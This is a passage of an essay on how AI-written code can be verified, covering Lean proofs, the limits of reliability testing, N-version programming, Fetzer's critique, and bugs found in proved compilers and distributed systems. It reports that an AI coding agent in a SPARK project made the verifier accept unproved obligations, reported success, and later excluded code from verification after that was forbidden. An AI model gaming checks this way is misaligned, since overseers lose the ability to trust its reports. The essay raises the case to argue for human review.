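Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant and programming language Lean, wants AI systems to prove that their code is correct. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he says that a kernel of a few thousand lines must check every step of the proof. He also says that the checking software must be separate from the AI system that wrote the code, and that it should be open source and not controlled by any one company. He sees a conflict of interest if the same company supplies both the AI and the verifier.

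De Moura also wants other people to write their own versions of the kernel. Versions already exist in C++, Rust and Lean itself, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), and a disagreement between them can expose a bug that no single version would reveal. De Moura said in an interview with Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), that two of these versions come with proofs of their own correctness.

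Somebody still has to specify what the code should do. De Moura suggests that a slow program that is obviously right can serve as the specification for a fast one, with the AI system proving that the two always give the same result. His main example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input smaller than 1 GiB. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the rewrite took about a week and that the proof runs to 32,000 lines. It also points out that the plain-language requirement doesn't mention the size limit.

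The theorem would also be true if the new library never made a file any smaller. And if Claude had misread the file format in the same way for both compression and decompression, the theorem might still hold while other programs couldn't open the files. The new version passed the existing zlib tests, which is evidence against both problems. Users therefore need to read the theorem and think about what it leaves out, even if they never read the code or the proof.

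The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. In *Prediction*, he expects that people will then look at AI-written code as rarely as they now look at a compiler's output. If the AI system wrote an invalid proof, the proof checker would reject it and the system would have to try again. He says this works only if the specification expresses what people actually want, and he admits that reading and writing specifications takes expertise. He was making a prediction, since a specialist still had to guide the proofs at the time.

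Schmidt asks for much less. He accepts that AI tools still make serious mistakes, but expects these to become rare and predictable, as they did in software that manages memory automatically. He may be right, but his prediction isn't a reason to trust a particular program today.

Some programmers already use unread code without proof that it is correct. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes his program ShellSyntaxTree, which splits text commands into their parts. He rarely reviews its code. He also wrote an AI assistant, with thousands of installations, that uses ShellSyntaxTree to decide which commands match patterns a person has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, the assistant may run something nobody approved. Stannard collects real commands from the assistant's logs and specifies the correct results. After every change, he reruns thousands of cases, which takes less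 than a minute.

Stannard gives three reasons why this works: the program has a narrow task and refuses commands too complicated to analyse, its results are easy to check, and he learns about failures quickly because he also runs the assistant. His check is much weaker than Freivalds's because it covers only the kinds of command in his collection. He says changes sometimes break things that used to work. He believes the vast majority of software projects don't meet his three conditions, and he advises people to read most of the code that AI systems write for them.

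## How much reliability testing can establish

After a program passes 2,995 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. That may be good enough for an app that blocks nuisance calls, but not for software that keeps an aircraft in the air. Halving the permitted failure rate roughly doubles the number of tests needed, and the most dangerous systems would need more tests than people can carry out. Defenders of proof and defenders of testing disagree about what to rely on when testing can't establish the required reliability.

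### A billion hours

The most widely quoted target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this target is less extreme than it looks. If a system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

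A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). This probability drops to 5 per cent when t is about 3/λ, which is the earlier bound measured in hours instead of uses.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
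| One in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use a stricter example of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. If ten copies were tested at once, about as many as they thought anyone could afford, the first failure would still take an average of 114,000 years to appear.

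Tests can sometimes run faster than real time by skipping the idle time between inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for that first failure shrinks to 16 months. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a manufacturer might now run a million simulated copies and accumulate three billion hours in four months. The bound would then apply to the flights the simulator generates. It would apply to real flights only if the simulator produced very rare combinations of weather, sensor faults and pilots' mistakes about as often as they really happen, and nobody has observed the aircraft for long enough to know how often that is.

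Testers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet their target, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The common faults appear early, and testers seldom meet the ones that remain. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

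### What a clean record predicts

Suppose we know nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance it will run for another t₀ hours is only one half.

To derive this, we treat all failure rates λ as equally likely at the start. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). Adding this up over all possible rates gives the area under a curve:

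```
∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = 1 / t₀          (λ from 0 to infinity)
```

For surviving t₀ hours and then another t, the area is 1/(t₀ + t). Dividing the second area by the first gives the probability of surviving the further t hours:

```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure is about 99 per cent, but the chance of a billion more hours without failure is one in a million. To have an even chance of a billion more, we would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure.

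The starting assumption is open to objection, because no true probability distribution is spread evenly over all rates up to infinity, and there are other ways to represent ignorance. A common one gives low rates more weight, in proportion to 1/√λ. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t₀ is then 71 per cent instead of 50. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would still take 333 million such hours of testing, which is out of reach.

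A much more optimistic prior would leave us more confident after testing. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we test for only 1,000 hours and want to end up with an even chance of a million hours without failure, we have to be nearly that confident before we start. The tests then add almost nothing, and we need some other reason for the belief.

### Several versions of one program

Engineers protect hardware against wear by installing several copies of a part and using the majority output. Copies of a program all have the same faults, so in N-version programming separate teams write versions from one specification. With three versions, the majority output can be wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small.

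If the failures of two versions of a program were independent, the probability of both failing on the same run would be the square of the probability of one failing. Suppose the program runs once a second and each version fails three times in ten million runs. A system that fails only when both versions do would then fail about once in a billion hours. Confirming the rate for one version takes ten million passed tests, which is less than four months at one test a second, so under independence four months of testing could replace 342,000 years.

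In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. The students worked without contact with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) explains that each program got its own random set of tests so that the screening wouldn't filter out faults the programs shared.

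Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs drawn from a realistic operational profile. Six of the versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99 per cent confidence.

Separately written versions of a program can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses. Two versions fail together once in 10,000 uses, whereas independent failures would coincide only once in a million.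 The difference arises because one version fails only when the input is hard, and the other then has a 0.1 probability of failing too.

AI coding tools make it easy to produce extra versions of a program, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

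Most of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of about 5, although a circle of radius 1 covers them. Using a different programming language often made no difference, since 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

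Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method. When they let every possible group of three versions vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups had no failures, compared with 56 per cent of single versions. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad version accounts for more than half of all the failures of single versions. Voting protects users well against a version like that but not against a mistake that two of the three versions share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

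Testers can't justify the calculation by testing whether their own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no shared failures. Someone who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a rate of three failures per ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

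### A part that may have no faults

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way to combine proof and testing. The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that someone might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

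Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand. If B has no faults, this cannot happen. To be on the safe side, Littlewood and Rushby assume that a faulty B fails every time A does. The probability that both fail is then at most

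```
p_A × p_B
```

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that B has a fault, the bound is one in 100,000.

Multiplying is valid here because whether B has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next. When A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it if B is faulty, but B is no more likely to be faulty. This reasoning treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but in practice people have to estimate them.

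The estimates of p_A and p_B may be linked. Suppose the assessors think it equally likely that the engineers understood the safety requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.01. If they understood them badly, p_A is 0.0019 and p_B is 0.19. The averages are 0.001 and 0.1, and multiplying them gives one in 10,000, but multiplying within each case and then averaging gives nearly twice as much. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues expect such links in practice.

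Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding to the product a probability, C, that both systems share a deeper mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement. They suggest a C of about one in 100,000, which is also the lowest value that British nuclear assessors usually accept for shared causes. With that value, however good the proof and the tests are, the estimated probability of failure cannot fall below about one in 100,000 demands. This is useful for a reactor that may rarely need its shutdown system, but it is far from one failure in a billion hours.

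Littlewood and Rushby describe p_B as the share of faulty programs among all those that the same kind of team and method might have produced for the same problem. Nobody has such a collection of programs to count, so in practice assessors estimate p_B by judgement. A machine-checked proof is a good reason to lower it, though the specification could still be wrong.

Still, a probability of perfection changes what we can predict from a record without failures. A system with no faults never fails, so if there is a 90 per cent chance that a system has none, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will run for any given period without failing. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about the same chance of going 30 years without a failure if the system just met the target of one failure in a billion hours. The other 10 per cent still matters, because a faulty system might fail every week.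 Testing can rule out a failure rate that high, though not one as low as one failure in a billion hours.

### When the inputs change

All these calculations rely on tests that resemble actual use. The designers of the first Ariane 5 rocket reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4 to measure the rocket's position and movement. Nobody had tested it for Ariane 5's flight conditions, and as a result the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996.

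One part of the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted, and the engineers had left this conversion unprotected to save processing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

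The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off on Ariane 5. It had been useful on Ariane 4 if a countdown stopped at the last moment, and the engineers kept it. The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's planned flight path, and that such a test would have exposed the fault before launch.

Ariane 4's flight record was evidence about how the software behaved under the conditions of those flights. But Ariane 4 had never reached the speeds that led to the loss of Ariane 5, so its record set no limit on how often the software would fail at those speeds.

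An attacker can also invalidate a reliability estimate, by deliberately replacing the operational profile with one that contains only the worst input. Suppose a program fails on just one 64-bit number. With random inputs, its failure rate is one in 18 billion billion, far better than any aircraft target, and a fuzzer trying a billion random inputs a second would need centuries to find the number. Someone who reads the code may find it in an afternoon and can then make the program fail every time.

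OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The Heartbleed bug was that OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. Ordinary software stated it correctly, so people could use the faulty version for two years without trouble. But an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to them in memory, including passwords and secret keys.

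Testing still has some value for security, because attackers also use fuzzers and a defender can find the easiest bugs first. But no number of successful runs on ordinary inputs supports the claim that a system is secure. That claim covers every input an attacker could send, so it needs an argument that does too, such as a proof.

### How regulators approve aircraft software

Regulators have to decide whether an aircraft may carry passengers, even though nobody can measure the software failure rate they would like to know. The guidelines for aircraft software don't use a failure rate. According to an edition from 1985, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, nobody could yet estimate the probability of software errors reliably enough to base certification on it. The billion-hour target officially did not cover software faults.

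The current guidelines, DO-178C, date from 2011 and follow the same approach. They sort software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. For the most critical level, the developer must meet 71 objectives. For example, each requirement must be traceable to the code that fulfils it, and people other than the author must check much of the work.

They also set a standard for how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. If the code contains the condition "A and (B or C)", the tests must show that A, B and C can each change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

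| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. A developer who meets this standard knows that the tests have exercised every part of every condition, but can't calculate a failure rate from that knowledge.

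A supplement called DO-333 allows developers to use formal proof instead of reviews or tests to meet some objectives. They must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property proved when it may be false, and still run tests on the actual hardware. Again, nobody turns a successful proof into a failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach demands a tiny failure rate and then accepts evidence that can't establish it. If a method had produced ten systems that all met the target, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the eleventh would meet it would be only 11/12. Usually, nobody knows whether the earlier systems met it. The officials were aware of the difficulty. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who headed avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus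 A320, which it had certified.

Other critics complain that the coverage standard is extremely expensive and that studies haven't shown it to be worth the money. They would prefer developers to present whatever direct evidence best suits the particular system to show that it is safe enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that where developers can measure reliability, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He accepts that measuring it won't always be practical.

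The best defence of the present system is its record. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus flight control systems, which use diverse software, have flown for a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure where that diversity was in place. But even 100 million hours without a failure would rule out only rates above three failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. This evidence is also available only after passengers have flown with the software, and strictly it applies only to the version they flew with.

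British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s barred designers from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 random tests can support a claim of that size, and the rest of the protection has to come from separate equipment, as at Sizewell B. This works well for a reactor because shutting it down makes it safe. An aircraft can't be safely shut down in flight, so its designers can't always limit their reliance on software to what testing can support.

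## Whether a proof says anything about the running program

When testing can't show that software is reliable enough, as with flight control, proof is the obvious alternative. But a proof is about the program's text, and an aircraft depends on a physical machine running a translation of that text. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what such a machine will do. We can now compare his argument with experience, because programs with machine-checked proofs have since failed and researchers have found where the mistakes were.

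### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's article in Communications of the ACM, *Program verification*, argues roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm is a logical structure, like a figure in geometry. Deduction can establish what follows from its definition.
2. A program that runs on a computer is a causal model of such a structure. It makes physical things happen, such as changes of voltage in a memory chip.
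3. Deduction shows only what follows from given premises. People can learn only from experience whether a physical thing behaves as the premises describe.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Fetzer thought people overlooked this because they use "program verification" for both. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of this sort was "not even a theoretical possibility".

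A machine running Hoare's division program may report a wrong remainder if radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds r, even though every line of his proof is right. In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle lists what else would have to work: the processor, the memory, the attached devices and the connections between them, and ultimately the physics of the transistors. Nobody could write down all of these conditions as premises of the proof.

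### What the replies establish

One can accept Fetzer's first three steps and still think proofs are useful, because a proof about a program is conditional. It shows that if the machine carries out each instruction as the model of the language describes, the program meets its specification on every input. Deduction establishes this if-then statement, and experience with the machine supports the assumption that it carries out instructions as described. Hoare included this assumption in 1969. Surveyors rely on geometry in the same way, although no theorem can guarantee that their instruments are straight.

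Hähnle uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. In his view, Fetzer shows that nobody can formally verify code but wrongly infers that nobody can verify programs. Hähnle also thinks the gap between program and code is small in practice. Hardware detects and corrects many of its own errors, and he thinks compilers and similar tools introduce "very few, if any".

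Hähnle adds that somebody has to decide how much of the machine to model. His example is a Java method that returns i + 1. The model can use unlimited integers or Java's own, which wrap round. Using Java's integers is accurate but makes multiplication surprisingly hard to specify, so most verifiers let users assume unlimited integers. He thinks this is often reasonable, because hardly anybody wants a program whose correctness relies on 2 × 2³⁰ being −2³¹. The risk is that faults like the one in binary search don't appear in the simpler model.

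Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, offers a counterexample. A specification may be a logical truth, such as the requirement that a program either print 7 or not print 7. Every program on every machine meets this specification, and the proof takes one step.

This refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. But the proof can do without a premise about the machine only because the specification lets the machine do anything. If a specification forbids something, the proof needs such a premise, and Fetzer denied only that a general method exists. Ladkin makes a more useful point, which is that Fetzer left specifications out of his argument and that people have to check those too.

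Another reply is that testing has the same weakness. Conclusions about running programs, whether from proofs or tests, are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. Someone who trusts a program after 2,995 passed tests assumes that the machine worked properly during the tests and will keep doing so. If Fetzer's argument were a reason to give up proof, it would also be a reason to give up testing. Still, a test has the advantage of running the compiler, the operating system and the processor together with the program, so it can expose mistakes in any of them.

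Fetzer was therefore right that a proof alone never guarantees that a machine will do anything useful. People also need evidence that the proof's assumptions are true. Proofs may still be useful, depending on how often their assumptions fail, which we can find out only by observation.

### Testing a proved compiler

Most proofs concern source code, so they assume that the compiler translates it correctly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recalls GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs for graphics processors are free of data races, in which the result depends on which part of a program reaches a piece of memory first. When its developer gave talks about it, people often asked whether they could trust the compiler. A student then built a random tester for graphics processor compilers and found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products.

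The student had adapted Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used it to test C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the team compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong, and the majority usually showed which.

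The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as signed integer overflow. A program that does any of these things may behave differently under two correct compilers, so Csmith has to generate programs that do none of them.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong machine code, including compilers that manufacturers use for safety-critical devices. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mistranslated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

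The majority vote could have misled the team if several compilers had made the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers convert programs into very different internal forms before optimizing them.

These results count against Hähnle's "very few, if any", though less than the total suggests. In an experiment with a million random programs, the newest version of GCC produced wrong machine code for about 54 of them and the newest version of LLVM, its main free rival, for about 2. Csmith is also designed to combine features of C in ways that people seldom do. Most programmers will rarely meet such a bug, but someone who has proved an operating system correct can't assume that the compiler will always translate it correctly.

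One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof. If a C program does nothing undefined and CompCert accepts it, the resulting machine code behaves as the C program should. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One affected this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. The code CompCert generated returned false, because it treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. All six bugs were in the part of CompCert that first processes the C text, and the proof did not cover that part.

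Two more bugs concerned the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, including its sign. The formal model of the processor omitted this limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary form, rejected the invalid instructions, so nobody received a faulty program.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the version under development produce wrong code. They found bugs in the optimization stages of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that intensive random testing had still found no bugs in the verified parts. The six years of tests didn't cover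 all of C, however, because in 2011 Csmith couldn't generate programs with some features, such as floating-point numbers, strings and recursion.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what else could go wrong. The proof relies on the proof assistant Coq, in which people have found about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that such a bug would let a faulty optimization through, because the developers would have to trigger it by accident in code that looks innocent, and the resulting mistake would have to be rare enough for tests to miss.

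They also give an example of a program that Coq proves will return true but that returns false when it runs. The program calls a function twice with the same argument and checks whether the results are equal. Coq treats the function as a mathematical one, so the results must be equal. But the function is written in another language, OCaml, and counts its own calls, so it returns 1 the first time and 2 the second. The proof is valid, but its assumption about the OCaml code is false.

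CompCert also calls outside functions, for example to decide which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory. Its proof doesn't assume that their results are right, and CompCert can check the results before using them.

### Bugs in proved distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages and keep copies of the same data, so the service survives if one crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines, including the proofs. The team read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and used a fuzzer that duplicated messages, changed their order and made disk operations fail. They reported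 their findings to the developers.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, although they searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk, or resulted from its assumptions about resources. For example, a Verdi server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request. The network may deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it received only the first piece. Verdi also regularly saved its data to disk, but it erased the old copy before safely storing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data.

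Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that allows duplicates. Suppose one user stores a blank entry and then replaces it with a question, and a second user reads the question and stores an answer. If a duplicate of the blank entry's message then reaches another server, it overwrites the question there. A third user then sees the answer without the question, which Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out.

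One of the eleven bugs crashed proved code when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. A Verdi function built a list of everything the server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. Every call used some of the stack, a limited area of memory that the proof treated as unlimited.

Three bugs affected the verification tools. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed immediately. The script that ran it looked for a line reporting the number of errors, found none reported, and stopped reading before the next line, which announced the crash. It then reported that the program was verified. Together, these two bugs would have made the tools accept any program. The third bug made the verifier report that it had found no errors when a user interrupted it. Neither false report came from the part of the tools that does the reasoning.

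We can sort the failures from both studies by where the mistake was, leaving out a few crashes of CompCert itself:

| Kind of mistake | CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | 0 | 2 | A check that was always true |
| Wrong model | 2 | 1 | Unlimited stack memory |
| Unproved part | 6 | 10 | A server that expected whole requests |
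| Tool bug | 0 | 3 | Success reported after a crash |

Whether a mistake counts as a wrong model or an unproved part is partly a matter of choice. Chapar's mistake could be blamed on the assumption that the network is reliable or on the code that failed to make it reliable. The table counts a mistake as a wrong model only if the proved code itself went wrong.

Sixteen of the 24 mistakes were in code that no proof covered. Developers can deal with these by proving more of the code, as CompCert's developer did. So most of the mistakes came from leaving software unproved, rather than from a difference between the logic of a proof and the behaviour of a physical machine. But neither study looked for hardware faults, and Fonseca and colleagues explicitly left out hardware and operating systems.

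For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues counted 555 bugs in a year of bug reports from four unproved distributed systems, and 12 of those bugs were in protocols. The totals aren't comparable, because most of these systems are far larger and have many more users. But each of the four had at least one protocol bug, including LogCabin, which has only 27,000 lines. This is good evidence that the proofs prevented the kind of mistake they were meant to prevent.

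### Secrets that leak through time

The original proof of the seL4 microkernel also assumed a correct compiler. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* describes how researchers later removed this assumption. They translated both the C code and the finished machine code into logic, then used Isabelle and an SMT solver to show that the machine code does only what the C code allows. If the compiler makes a mistake that changes the kernel's behaviour, this proof should fail. The proof then depends on the formal model of the processor matching the processor itself.

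In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that exploit this gap. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need next and carrying them out early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast memory.

An attacker can make the processor fetch a memory location that depends on a secret. If the secret is 7, for example, the processor fetches the seventh in a row of locations. The attacker then times a read of each one. The seventh is faster because it is already in the cache, so the attacker learns that the secret is 7.

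During such an attack, the kernel can compute everything correctly and still leak the secret. The seL4 developers had proved in 2013 that the kernel can keep one program's data from another, but their model described the contents of memory and registers, not how long instructions take, and they had said that the proof didn't cover timing leaks. Their model belongs with the wrong ones, though it would be fairer to call it incomplete. This case is also the closest to Fetzer's argument, because nobody could have discovered the leak by studying the program's text. Researchers can add time to the model, but then somebody has to measure real processors to check the new model.

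Philipp had the same problem with his agents' cryptographic software. A program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong letter gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more letters before that point are right. A proof that the answer is right doesn't cover this difference in timing. Philipp used two testing tools to check whether the running time of some modules depended on secret data, and he counts their timing as validated, not proved.

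### Where deduction stops

A better model cannot help if the specification is wrong. To prove that a specification expresses what people want, somebody would first have to write down precisely what they want. That text would be another specification, which would need the same kind of proof. So at some point a person has to judge whether a specification is right, by reading it or by looking at examples of what it allows.

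One of the two specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was an easily missed omission in IronFleet's specification. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, receives no reply and sends the request again, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. When Fonseca's team changed seven lines to switch off the protection against repeated requests, the server still passed verification.

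The team also used deduction to examine the specification. They combined it with the specification of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. A proof can reveal such a consequence, but a person has to recognize that nobody wants it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

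### What the proofs in Ada/SPARK missed

The agents in Philipp's project had a proof for every obligation, but some of their software was still wrong. One fault was in an implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely. The two computers first agree on a secret value K and a value H calculated from their exchange. Each then derives the encryption keys by hashing K, H, a label and a session identifier in that order. The agent's code swapped H and the label.

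The verifier reported no error, because nobody had stated the order as a property to prove. The opening exchange also seemed to work, since it depends only on H. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had only tested two copies of its program against each other, the test would have passed, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

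The fault in FrodoKEM, one of the encryption schemes, was similar. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs covered only run-time errors, so they didn't check the number of bits. The code passed the official test vectors, which are inputs with published correct outputs, for the smallest version but failed them for the larger ones, which exposed the fault.

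Human review caught a different kind of problem. SPARK has a command that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. When an agent couldn't prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it used this command on them and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this use in the agents' instructions. Later, the agent excluded many pieces of code from verification instead. A complete ban on such exclusions wouldn't work, because SPARK can't model some necessary code, such as the code that handles network connections. So a person has to read at least the code that the agent excluded and the statements that it had the verifier accept without proof.

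Philipp suggests that standards bodies should also publish their standards as formal specifications. The swapped values in SSH would then have caused a proof to fail. People would still have to check the formal standard, but they could do it once, together, instead of separately in every project.

### Finding out what people want

Most software has no published standard, only a request in ordinary language. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls translating such requests into checkable specifications a "grand challenge" for AI-written code. He warns that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

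His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. An AI tool will probably choose the first without asking.

Lahiri's short specification for the second meaning requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input and no other numbers. This settles the ambiguity, but the specification would also accept 4, 3, 1, 1, which is in the wrong order and repeats the 1.

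Lahiri recommends looking for such gaps by testing the specification before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept the right output for each test input and reject versions of that output that a tool has altered. He applies this to an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it accepts an empty result for any two lists. Altering the outputs exposed this, because the specification still accepted them after elements were removed. The method depends on good tests, however, and somebody has to know the right outputs.

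TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, checks what a program should do by asking the user. An AI model writes several candidate programs for the same request, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the elements shared by two lists, TiCoder might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 and ask whether the output should be 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the programs that return 2, 2. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri acknowledges that specifying large systems, with many parts that change over time, is still an open problem.

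Users can answer such questions even if they can't read a formal specification, so this approach is promising for people who don't read the code either. But TiCoder generates questions only where the candidate programs disagree. If they all contain the same mistake, as many of the AI-written programs did in Ron and colleagues' experiment, the user never gets a question about it.

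## Whether a proof that nobody reads gives knowledge

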